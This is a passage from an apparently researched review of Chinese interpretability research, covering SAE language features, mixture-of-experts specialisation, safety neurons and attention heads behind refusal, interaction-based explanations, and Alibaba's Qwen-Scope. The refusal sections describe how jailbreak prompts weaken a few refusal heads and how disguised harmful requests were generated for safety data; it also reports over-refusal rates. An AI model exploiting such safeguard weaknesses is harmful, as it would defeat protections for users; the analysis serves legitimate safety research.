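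The entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Ou and colleagues interpret the bend as a phase change, in which the model goes from working out which connections to use to improving the computation along them. They tested this in GPT-2 small by taking the set of connections from one checkpoint and using it at all the others. Up to the bend, every set performed about equally well. By the end of training, the sets from after the bend did 54 percent better on average than the sets from before it, so the choice of connections around the bend matters for later performance.

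The evidence for two phases comes mainly from the GPT-2 models. The bend came after seven passes through the training data in GPT-2 small and after four in GPT-2 medium. In TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 (1.1 and 1.3 billion parameters), it came after only one, which leaves almost no first phase to observe and looks much like a learning curve that simply flattens.

During the first phase, heads that move information about the subject to the end of the prompt appeared in the middle and later layers. The early layers seemed to enrich what they store about each person only after that. The models also learned new facts faster when they already had some information about the subject. Both results fit the France example, in which later heads extract what earlier layers have prepared, but the largest model here had 1.3 billion parameters.

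### Features for single languages

Tang and colleagues found that switching off a model's French neurons also hurt its Spanish. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) tried the same with SAE features in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Boyi Deng, at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), had a co-author at Sichuan University and later became the first author of Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. The team used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the narrow Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, rather than training its own dictionaries.

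The researchers ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through each model, so that the meaning stayed constant and the language changed. For every feature they computed

ν = (mean activation in one language) − (average of its mean activations in the other nine)

and called the features with the highest ν specific to that language. In most languages, the top feature was far ahead of the rest.

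The team tested whether these features respond to more than vocabulary by ending Spanish sentences with a French or Korean noun. The Spanish feature was more active on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the French or Korean feature was less active. Both effects were larger for French than for Korean. The Spanish feature probably also tracks the language of the surrounding text, since a feature that detected only Spanish words would not become more active on a foreign noun.

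The causal test removed a feature's direction from the residual stream:

x′ = x − (d · x) d

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Removing the top two features for a language raised prediction loss much more in that language than in others. In some layers, removing both French features raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone.

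Calling these features "language-specific" is a little too strong. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing the French features noticeably damaged Spanish in some layers. The measure ν allows this overlap because it compares a feature's mean activation in one language with its average over the other nine. If a feature has a mean activation of 10 in French, 9 in Spanish and 0 elsewhere, ν is 9 for French and about 8 for Spanish. Comparing each language with the highest mean among the others, instead of their average, would exclude such features. The intervention also does more than switch off a feature, because it removes everything along d, including parts of other features that overlap with d.

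Deng and colleagues then used the features to control which language a model writes in. A common method adds a fixed vector, the difference between the average activations in two languages, at every token. They added it only at tokens where the top two features of the language they were switching from were active. Their method worked best when they applied it to three consecutive layers, while the common method did worse when applied to more than one layer. Across three models and nine languages, their method switched the language more often in 21 of 27 cases and did less damage to other languages in 25. Its success rate differed from the common method's by anywhere from 13 percentage points lower to 14 higher.

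The SAE features only determine where to apply the steering vector, which does not come from an SAE. A simple classifier that recognises each token's language might do this equally well. The result therefore shows that the features detect languages reliably, but it is weaker evidence on whether an SAE is the best way to steer.

### What the experts in a mixture specialise in

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Earlier researchers had counted how often each expert received tokens from sources such as code or academic papers, and disagreed about whether experts specialise by subject. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at ByteDance's research division Seed and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, uses features to study this question. The model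 studied is Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

The team trained its own TopK SAEs, with 1,048,576 features each, on the output of layers 4, 30 and 46. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of the outputs of the active experts, so the strength of an active feature splits into one part per expert:

f = g₁ (w · u₁) + g₂ (w · u₂) + … + b

Here u₁ is the output of expert 1, g₁ is the weight the router gives it, w is the feature's encoder row and b is a constant. The split is exact and needs no gradients.

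At layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature on a given token supplied 51 percent of the total on average, while the largest router weight was 23 percent. Picking out the largest contribution exaggerates this gap. Even if eight experts had equal router weights and their contributions varied at random (following an exponential distribution), the largest share would average 34 percent.

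Averages over the whole corpus are better evidence, because random variation mostly cancels out. Zhuo and colleagues define an expert as dominant for a feature if it supplies at least 20 percent of the feature's activation on average. An even split over all 128 experts would give each one 0.8 percent. In each of the three layers, between 57 and 62 percent of the features had exactly one dominant expert. About 40 percent of all pairs of experts shared no features.

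GPT-5.5 labelled up to 2,000 features per expert at layer 30, using both strong and randomly chosen activations, which avoids a weakness of the Llama Scope evaluation. Java development accounted for 87 percent of the labels for expert 50's features, compared with 2 percent for features from other experts. Expert 57 specialised in website front ends and expert 1 in geometry. These specialities are narrower than "code" or "mathematics", which may be why the earlier counts gave conflicting answers. Some experts combine unrelated subjects, such as expert 72, which covers algorithms and physical fitness.

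Of the 128 experts, 28 are for programming and 20 for mathematics, while art appears in only one label. The team suspects that this imbalance reflects the training data, which Alibaba has not disclosed. Another 21 experts deal mainly with the form of a text, such as punctuation, tables and garbled characters, which a list of subjects drawn up in advance would have missed.

The label "conditional reasoning and self-correction" needs particular caution because the features behind it could simply be responding to words like "wait", as Ma and colleagues found apparent reasoning features in Llama often do. The SAE also leaves 25 percent of the variance at layer 30 unexplained, so the descriptions of the experts miss some of what they do. The main limitation is that Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether removing an expert makes its features disappear and worsens performance in its speciality,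 which they propose as a prediction for later work.

### Which parts of a model does refusal depend on?

Most Chinese research on the mechanisms of safety has started from an intervention. Chen, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for the neurons that change when a model learns to avoid harmful answers (*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2024). They trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) to follow instructions, then trained each further for safety. They compared every neuron's activation in the two versions of each model while both generated answers, and took the neurons that differed most as candidate safety neurons.

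To test the candidate neurons, they ran the safe version of the model, copied those neurons' activations into the other version, let that version write the next token, and repeated this until the answer was complete. Ordinary activation patching changes a single prediction, so it is little help in judging whether a long answer is harmful.

Copying about 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6 percent of each model's total, restored more than 90 percent of the safe version's performance, as scored by a model trained to rate harm. Copying random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The average is lower when recovery is measured as a share of the improvement from safety training. Calculated that way from the published scores, it is 84 percent across three models and four sets of harmful prompts, with a range from 67 to 104 percent. That is still a large effect for so few neurons. Five training runs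 with different random seeds produced almost the same set of neurons.

Chen and colleagues also used the neurons to explain why safety training often makes a model less helpful. Training for helpfulness changed many of the same neurons, about 15,000, but required different activations. When the team copied those activations from a helpful model into a safe one, the safe model became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Neurons that changed in training for reasoning overlapped much less, so these are not just neurons that change in any training.

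It is unclear what the neurons do. The team found that they promote words for food, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. The experiment also partly determined their location in the MLPs, because the training method could only rescale activations in those layers, so any change in the model's behavior had to begin there. Companies usually adjust all of a model's weights, including those of attention, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how this would affect the result. The abstract of the revised version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, repeats the main finding and adds that the copied activations left general ability intact.

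The most useful result may be a simple classifier that uses the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of a prompt to predict whether the answer will be harmful. It was right 79 percent of the time on sets of prompts it had not been trained on. That is too unreliable for it to be the only safeguard, but it can flag a harmful answer before the model writes anything.

Other groups have found that refusal also depends on attention. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, USTC, Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, reports that individual attention heads can strongly affect whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university,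 similarly found that refusal depended on a few heads in four chat models from Meta and Alibaba. These heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, and prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards tended to reduce their influence.

To address this weakness, Huang and colleagues switch off random attention heads during training, so that refusal cannot depend on only a few of them. Afterwards, refusal depended on more heads, and the models resisted several common attacks considerably better without becoming much less useful. An attacker who knows about the defence might still find a way around it. The experiments on heads used only 50 harmful prompts and an automatic judge, which can mistake a confused answer for a safe one. When the team disabled many heads in one Qwen model, nearly half of the answers became vague, which the team rightly does not count as restored safety.

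The findings that point to a few heads and to 20,000 neurons are compatible because the experiments test different things. Removing a part tests whether the model needs it, while copying activations into an unsafe model tests whether they are enough to make it safe. The model may need a few heads to recognise a harmful request before many neurons produce the refusal, but none of these studies traced the connection between those heads and neurons.

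*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) adds some evidence about where in the model recognition happens. It compares the activations for pairs of requests at each layer. In the early layers, the activations for a harmless and a harmful request are as similar as those for two harmless ones. In the middle layers, the activations for the harmful request begin to differ, and the gap then widens quickly. This agrees with the position of the heads, but it is only a correlation, because a layer's activations can differ between two requests without that difference causing the model to refuse.

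### Explaining a network by AND and OR

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes a network by how its output changes when one hides parts of the input. Take an input of n parts, such as words, image patches or stones on a Go board, and let v(T) be the network's output when only the parts in the set T are visible. The AND interaction of a set S is

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

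where T runs over all subsets of S, and |S| is the number of parts in S. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) also uses an older name for it, the Harsanyi interaction.

Suppose a network scores how positive a phrase is. It gives 0 for an empty input, −1 for "not", 3 for "good" and −2 for "not good". The interaction of the two words is −2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −4. This effect disappears if either word is hidden. The interactions of all visible words and combinations add up to the output, here −1 + 3 − 4 = −2.

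*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) stresses that such a sum reproduces the output on every masked version of the input. This alone is unremarkable, because it is true of any function. With ten words, the formula turns 1,024 outputs into 1,024 interactions and back. The important claim is that interactions in trained networks are sparse, meaning that nearly all are close to zero and a few large ones almost reproduce the output on all the masked inputs. The group calls these large ones "interaction primitives" and treats them as the network's concepts.

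*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) lists three conditions for a proof that a network is sparse. The network must have no interactions among very many parts of the input (in Go, for example, more than 70 stones). Its output must fall steadily as one hides more of the input. The output must also be neither too low on masked inputs nor too high on complete ones. The "not good" network breaks the second condition, because its average output rises from −2 with nothing hidden to 1 with one word hidden, then falls to 0 with both hidden. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that breaks them may still be sparse, but one has to measure whether it is.

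Some simple rules also need a great many AND interactions. If the output is 1 whenever at least one of ten words is present, all 1,023 possible combinations have a nonzero AND interaction. The group therefore adds OR interactions:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T)

N∖T means that every part except those in T is visible. With this definition, the same rule needs one interaction. To use both AND and OR interactions, the method splits the output v into v/2 + γ for AND and v/2 − γ for OR. It chooses γ for each masked input to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions, so some of the sparsity may come from this search. The method finds a compact description of the network's output, but others nearly as compact may exist.

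Noise is another difficulty. The group's paper *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) notes that small disturbances in the output can greatly change the interactions, especially those among many parts. An interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small independent errors in those outputs grow about 32-fold. To counter this, the group learns a small noise term for each output and subtracts it before computing the interactions. This should help if the term stays very small, but it also gives the search another way to remove inconvenient interactions.

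Another objection is that the method does not explain a mechanism. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) argues that the network as a whole must behave as if it computed the AND, even if no single neuron does. That is correct, but it is a weaker explanation than a circuit. OpenMOSS could identify the feature that acted as an AND gate in Othello-GPT, whereas an interaction between "not" and "good" does not show which layer combines them.

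In return, the method needs no dictionary and can compare networks with entirely different internals. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) uses it to study the effects of deleting some of a network's parameters. With SAEs, researchers would first have to match the features of the two networks, as OpenMOSS did for Pythia and Mamba. However, the number of masked inputs doubles with each added part. Ten parts require 1,024 runs of the network and 20 require more than a million, so researchers have to divide a long text into a few large pieces.

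### Methods, model sizes and dictionaries

The studies of language models differ in subject but have similar designs:

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What it examines | Main test | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 1.1 billion | Connections between components | Removing connections | None |
| Ou and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Connections between components | Running circuits alone | None |
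| Chen and colleagues | About 7 billion | MLP neurons | Copying activations | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7 billion | Attention heads | Removing heads | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 8 billion | Attention heads | Removing heads | None |
| Deng and colleagues | 9 billion | SAE features | Removing directions | Reused |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 30 billion | SAE features and experts | Splitting activations | Own |

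Five of these seven studies use no dictionary, but the seven are a selection, so that proportion is only a rough guide. Removing or copying the original parts of a model gives direct evidence about causes without training an SAE, but the researcher may learn where something happens without learning what it is. The Tsinghua neurons that promote food words and brackets are the clearest example.

Six of the seven studies use only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The exception is by Zhuo and colleagues, who had a company as a partner and were the only group to train their own SAEs. Deng and colleagues could test features causally in three models because DeepMind and OpenMOSS had already trained the SAEs. No study in the table intervenes on features in a model above 9 billion parameters.

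## What does Alibaba use Qwen-Scope for, and does it work?

Alibaba has gone further than those university groups by intervening on features in a 30-billion-parameter model to stop it from repeating itself. Qwen (2026), the company's model team, released a suite of SAEs called Qwen-Scope on 30 April 2026, and published the technical report, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), as a preprint in May. The team argues that researchers mostly use SAEs to describe finished models and could also use them to build better ones. It tries six uses: steering a model's output, choosing benchmarks, detecting toxic text, writing safety data, training models not to mix languages, and training them not to repeat themselves.

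### What Alibaba released

Qwen-Scope has 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Five of the models are ordinary transformers with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and two are mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 35 billion. Each group has one SAE for the residual stream after each layer, and the SAEs use the standard TopK rule with K set to 50 or 100. For the ordinary models, the two groups differ only in K. For the mixture-of-experts models, the SAEs with K = 100 also have four times as many features, so a user who compares the groups can't tell whether a difference comes from K or from the number of features.

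Alibaba Cloud says it trained the SAEs on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' own training data. That should suit the SAEs to what the models learned, but nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a rival set of SAEs trained on public text for Qwen3's chat models, also points out that Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream and mostly base models. The exception is Qwen3.5-27B, for which Alibaba used the chat version. Qwen-Scope can show which features are present at a layer, but it has no transcoders or attention dictionaries, so it does not support the kind of circuit tracing that OpenMOSS does.

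The suite is also becoming dated. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba was releasing models with a newer architecture by December 2026.

The Qwen team gives no figures for how well the SAEs reconstruct activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for six of the SAEs, all for Qwen3-8B. A few tokens in this model, usually the first in a text, have far larger activations than the rest, which complicates the measurement. The Qwen team had excluded such outliers from the SAEs' training data. When Delisle and Tan excluded them too, the SAEs left 21 to 33 percent of the variance unexplained. In the same study, Llama Scope's residual-stream SAEs left 32 to 42 percent unexplained, but they used only about 30 features per token on that text. The models also differ,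 so the comparison shows that Qwen-Scope is in the normal range but not which suite is better.

The outliers made up about 0.8 percent of the tokens, as expected if they were the first tokens of the 128-token passages. How well the SAEs reconstruct them depends on the layer. When Delisle and Tan included them at layer 7, the total error was larger than if the SAE had output the average activation every time. At layer 30, including them cut the unexplained share to 6 or 7 percent, so the SAEs reconstruct them well there. At layer 18 the share also fell, but the SAEs made large errors outside the one direction in which the outliers mainly differ from other tokens. Discarding the first token is therefore safer, at least in the early and middle layers.

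### What should count as useful?

An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, so it is a practical tool only if it does something that less compute-intensive methods don't. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose SAE probes brought no overall gain on 113 classification tasks, also tested several other claimed advantages of SAEs, including robustness when the test data differ from the training data. On eight tasks they changed the test data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations was often more robust to these changes than the SAE probes were.

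SAEs looked more promising for properties spread over several tokens, and for finding mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in a dataset, but the simple methods did equally well once the researchers improved them. An SAE result in such studies may therefore look impressive until somebody puts the same effort into the alternative.

Alibaba uses its SAEs for interventions as well as classification, but the record on interventions is more mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which removing SAE features was the better way to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. In another, SAE features were worse than other methods at making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons. Papers also disagree about steering. *AxBench* has the subtitle "Steering LLMs? Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", and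 *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, lists a response called "Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines".

The Qwen team's experiments vary a lot in what they compare SAEs with:

| Use | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Steering | Nothing |
| Choosing benchmarks | Rankings from real evaluations, but no other way of predicting them |
| Detecting toxic text | No other classifier |
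| Writing safety data | Real data and untargeted synthetic data |
| Training against language mixing | Ordinary fine-tuning, a penalty and reinforcement learning |
| Training against repetition | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

The last three comparisons are more informative because they show whether the whole method beats ordinary training. But none of the baselines, as the team describes them, replaces only the SAE features with something simpler and keeps the rest of the method. The experiments can therefore show that a method works, but not that it needs an SAE.

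### Steering

To steer a model, the Qwen team changes the residual stream at a layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activation, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. This formula adds the same amount whatever the activation is, whereas the method in Boyi Deng's earlier paper on language features removed whatever the activation contained along d. If d has length 1 and the activation has a component of 3 along it, α = −3 cancels that component. With α = −10, the component becomes −7, a value ordinary text might never produce.

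Researchers usually choose the feature by comparing average activations on examples with and without some property, such as a writing style, or by searching automatically generated feature labels.

In the first of the team's two examples, a Qwen3 model included Chinese text in its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features by how strongly they were active on that answer, found one for Chinese near the top (number 6159), and suppressed it. The model then answered entirely in English. In the second example, the model was continuing a story in modern Chinese, and strengthening a feature for classical Chinese made it switch to a classical literary style.

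Both interventions had the effects expected from the features' labels, so the features probably influence the language and style of the output. But two examples are very little evidence that the tool is useful. The team doesn't say how often such interventions succeed or how often they damage the answer. It also didn't try the simpler step of adding "answer only in English" to the prompt. The first example is more valuable as a diagnosis, because it gave the team a quantity to track in its later work on language mixing.

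### Choosing benchmarks

AI companies test each new version of a model on dozens of benchmarks, and many of the questions are nearly interchangeable. For example, a problem that asks what percentage of spools are a given colour tests the same skill as one that asks this about socks. The Qwen team wanted to find this redundancy without running many models on every benchmark.

It first defined redundancy by what happens to a ranking of models. Take n random questions from a benchmark with N questions, rank the models by their scores on those n, and compare the ranking with the one from the full benchmark. The team used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely. A τ of 0.8 means that 90 percent of all pairs of models are in the same order. If τ_n is the average over many random subsets of size n, the redundancy is

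R = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N) / N

A high R means that a small subset is enough to rank the models.

The substitute uses one model and its SAE. For each question, the team recorded which features were active on the last token. Let F be the number of different features that the whole benchmark activates, and c_n the average share of them that n random questions activate. Then

R̂ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

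Suppose a benchmark has four questions that all activate the same 50 features. Any one question covers all 50, so every c_n is 1 and R̂ = 4/50 = 0.08. If each question instead activates 50 features that no other question activates, the values of c_n are ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, F is 200, and R̂ = 2.5/200 = 0.0125.

Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between R and R̂ was about 0.85. With so few benchmarks, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95, and the uncertainty is larger still because several of them are versions of MMLU. The 26 ranked models were pretraining checkpoints that differed in training time and data mixture. Differences in training time are probably easier to detect with a few questions than differences between rival finished models.

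The main doubt is whether the correlation has anything to do with SAEs. Larger benchmarks tend to score higher on both measures because a fixed number of questions is a smaller share of a large benchmark. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems, scored as more redundant than MMLU-Redux, which has 3,000 questions, and SuperGPQA had fairly low redundancy despite having more than 26,000. But the team doesn't report how well size alone predicts R, or whether counting distinct words would work as well as counting features.

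The Qwen team also measured how much the features activated by two math benchmarks overlap. MATH, a collection of competition problems, activates 63 percent of the features that GSM8K activates. GSM8K activates only 10 percent of the features that MATH activates, so MATH activates about 6.3 times as many in total. The team concludes that a company already using MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss.

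That conclusion is too strong. More than a third of GSM8K's features are missing from MATH, and a set as large as MATH's would include some of almost any benchmark's features. A comparison with unrelated questions would show how much of the 63 percent overlap is specific to mathematics. Features on the last token may also reflect a question's format as much as the skill it tests, which could partly explain why the coding benchmarks overlap so much with one another.

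There is better evidence for the weaker claim that overlap is informative. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap correlated at 0.68 with the similarity of the models' scores. Models trained for longer do better on everything, which makes all benchmarks look alike. After the team corrected for this by using MMLU as a measure of general ability, the correlation rose to 0.76. Overlap is therefore a reasonable first filter for anyone choosing among many benchmarks, provided they check the choice with real evaluations.

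### Detecting toxic text

For toxicity, the team used about 5,000 examples in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic. It set aside 1,000 per language for testing and used the rest to find features in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Each feature's score was

Δ = (share of toxic texts on which it fires) − (share of clean texts on which it fires)

where a feature "fires" on a text if it is active on at least one token. The team took the one to ten features with the highest Δ at a layer and classified a text as toxic if any of them fired.

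In English, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both models. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the rule catches. Flagging every text would score 0.67 here, so the rule is much better than that baseline, but its score is less impressive than it looks. The reported score is from the layer that did best on the test data, which inflates it. The effect is probably small, because the layer whose best feature had the highest Δ on the other examples was usually the best layer or close to it.

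Toxicity features found in English also worked quite well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The larger model did better. When the team searched for toxicity features separately in each language, the lists overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages. Some of the features must represent something broader than English swear words, since they transfer to Russian, but they don't represent toxicity independently of language.

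The team didn't compare the rule with any other classifier, so it is unclear whether the SAE helped. The team stresses that the method needs no training once the SAE exists, and that it keeps 99 percent of its performance with a tenth of the examples. But using labelled examples to pick features is a simple form of training. Logistic regression on the raw activations would need the same examples and very little computing time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found it hard to beat even when data was scarce, when the language changed, and when information came from many tokens.

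The rule has an advantage in transparency, because a moderator can see which feature fired on which word. But it may be less suitable for long texts. A feature that fires by mistake on one token in 1,000 would flag about 39 percent of clean 500-token texts, if the mistakes are independent. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but also miss some toxic texts.

### Writing safety data

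Companies teach chat models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on examples, but those examples may not include rare kinds of harm. The Qwen team proposed finding safety-related features that the existing examples never activate and writing new examples for those features.

The team used the SAE at layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, which has about 65,000 features. They had a language model classify each feature as relevant or irrelevant to safety training, based on its label. They then looked for relevant features that never fired on a sample of WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. For each of these missing features, they used a language model to write a direct request based on the label, then disguised versions like those people use to get around safeguards. They added refusals to the harmful requests and helpful answers to the others, and kept only the examples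 that activated the intended feature.

The new examples covered 99.74 percent of the target features, far more than the same number of real or untargeted synthetic ones. This is almost true by construction, since the team had discarded every example that missed its target. What matters is how the model behaves after training:

| Safety data added to general training data | Attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Accuracy (%) |
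|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 real | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-driven synthetic | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

The feature-driven data clearly beat the other sets of 8,000 on accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of error, but the whole gain comes from harmless prompts. The model refused 20.5 percent of them instead of 34.5 or 36 percent, while slightly more attacks succeeded. The rates are all multiples of half a percent, which suggests about 200 prompts of each kind. With that many, the rise in successful attacks could easily be chance, but the drop in refusals is unlikely to be. The method usefully made the model less overcautious, but the team aimed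 to teach refusal in rare harmful cases, and these results show no improvement there.

Alibaba Cloud says in its announcement that the method makes training data about 15 times more efficient. The figure presumably comes from comparing the 8,000 examples with the 120,000 real ones, which gave similar accuracy. The estimate is fragile because accuracy does not rise steadily with the amount of real data; 40,000 examples gave a worse result than 8,000. A few more training runs at each size would show how much of this variation is noise.

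It is also unclear what the SAE contributed, because the untargeted synthetic data was written without a list of gaps to fill. A fairer baseline would have a language model read the existing data, list the missing kinds of harm and write examples of them. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from looking for gaps at all rather than from using SAE features to find them.

### Training a model not to mix languages

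Multilingual models occasionally switch to the wrong language in the middle of an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to prevent this because it trains the model on good answers and never penalizes the switch. The Qwen team traced the problem to the language features that Deng's earlier paper had identified. The encoder's score for the Chinese feature rose gradually in the tokens before an unexpected switch to Chinese and peaked at the switch. Subtracting the feature's direction at the last token before the switch made switching less frequent, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction made almost no difference.

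The team then built the suppression into fine-tuning, a method it calls SASFT. To discourage switches to Chinese, it adds a penalty on text in every other language:

L = L_text + λ Σ ReLU(f_s − α_j)

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, the sum runs over the features s for Chinese, f_s is a feature's score before the TopK rule, and α_j is its average score in language j. The penalty is averaged over the training text. If the average for English is −2, a score of −3 on an English token adds no penalty and a score of 1 adds a penalty of 3. The average is a better cut-off than zero because the score can rise far above its normal level before a switch and still be negative.

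The experiments tested switching to Chinese, Russian and Korean in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with two amounts of training data. The team published detailed results for two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. SASFT had the lowest rate of switching in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, language and amount of data. The other methods were ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a different penalty, and fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

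With the larger amount of data, SASFT cut the small model's rate of switching to Chinese from 0.81 percent of answers under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.22 percent, and its rate of switching to Korean from 0.36 percent to zero. In the larger model, it cut switches to Korean from 0.43 to 0.07 percent, but switches to Chinese, the most common kind, fell only from 0.96 to 0.66 percent, and GRPO reduced them to 0.70 percent. SASFT therefore has little advantage over GRPO in the case that probably matters most to Alibaba.

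The method had small effects on other abilities, some of them negative. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 2 points lower on MMLU, about 3 lower on HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and more than 2 higher on a coding test. The rival methods caused similar losses, and in one case a much bigger one.

This is the best evidence Alibaba offers for SAEs as a tool. The problem is real, the baselines are serious, and the method follows from a finding about the model's internals. But language features are also the easiest kind to replace without an SAE. The team selected its features by comparing their average activations in one language with those in the others. Taking the same difference between the model's raw activations also gives a direction, which could be used in the same loss. Deng's earlier study had already used such a difference for steering,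 and it was sometimes as effective as the study's own method.

### Training a model not to repeat itself

For the sixth use, the team first tried to steer models towards better answers during reinforcement learning, so that the models could learn from their own improved output. This failed because steering could not make a model get a long chain of reasoning right. Steering also risked making the text less fluent, and the model would then have learned to imitate that text.

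So the team used steering to produce bad answers instead. Models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, but too rarely for reinforcement learning to encounter it often. To find the features involved, the researchers collected such loops and compared the activations on a token's first and last appearances. The token is the same both times, so a feature that becomes much stronger is probably responding to the repetition. Strengthening these features caused loops in normal answers, and suppressing them reduced loops in answers prone to them.

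The same features were also active when a model had good reason to repeat something, such as when a user asked it to restate the question. A penalty like the one for languages might therefore have made the model worse at quoting. Looking at individual features has the practical benefit of revealing this risk before training.

The training method is a form of DAPO, which, like the related GRPO, scores each answer against others to the same prompt. In every group, the model writes all but one of the answers normally, and the team steers the last one towards repetition. Suppose a group has eight answers, and a good one earns a reward of 1 and a repetitive one earns 0. If all eight are good, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If one is repetitive, the average is 0.875, so that answer scores far below average and the others slightly above. The model can therefore learn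 to avoid repetition without first having to produce it unsteered.

The team tested this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters and measured repetition on about 10,000 prompts. Ordinary DAPO reduced the share of looping answers only a little. With the steered answers, the share fell sharply early in training and ended very low in all three models. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test also improved. In the largest model, they rose from 76.6 to 82.4 with the steered answers and to 77.6 with ordinary DAPO. This may be because fewer solutions got stuck in a loop before reaching an answer, though the team did not check this. The two larger models were slightly worse at following instructions after the steered training than after ordinary DAPO.

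The consistent result across three sizes is strong evidence that the method reduces loops. But repetitive text is very easy to produce without steering. A short program could copy a sentence 50 times into an otherwise normal answer, or the team could have prompted the model to repeat itself. Steered loops may be more useful because they look more like the model's own failures, and an experiment comparing both kinds would settle whether they are. The approach is more promising for rare faults that a simple program can't imitate, such as a subtle error in reasoning, if a feature for the fault exists.

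### The licence

Alibaba calls Qwen-Scope open source, but its licence terms are stricter than those of Llama Scope, which OpenMOSS released under Apache 2.0. Qwen's model card for one group of SAEs lists the licence as "other", with the name "qwen". Alibaba Cloud's earlier, similarly named *Qwen License Agreement* (2024) allows commercial use but requires separate permission for products with more than 100 million monthly users. It also requires anyone who uses the material to improve an AI model and then distributes that model to credit Qwen in the documentation. Whether these terms apply to Qwen-Scope depends on the licence file for each group of SAEs.

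The model card also forbids using interpretability tools "to interfere with model capabilities" except for scientific research, and forbids producing harmful content, including anything that violates "socialist core values". Users who break these rules lose their permission automatically, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean.

Taken literally, the first rule could cover a company that suppresses a Chinese-language feature in its own product, a use that Alibaba advertises. Alibaba may never enforce it that way, but the wording is a risk for businesses and for safety researchers who need to generate harmful text to test a defence. The risk is small for university researchers who only study the features.

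### Work at other Chinese companies

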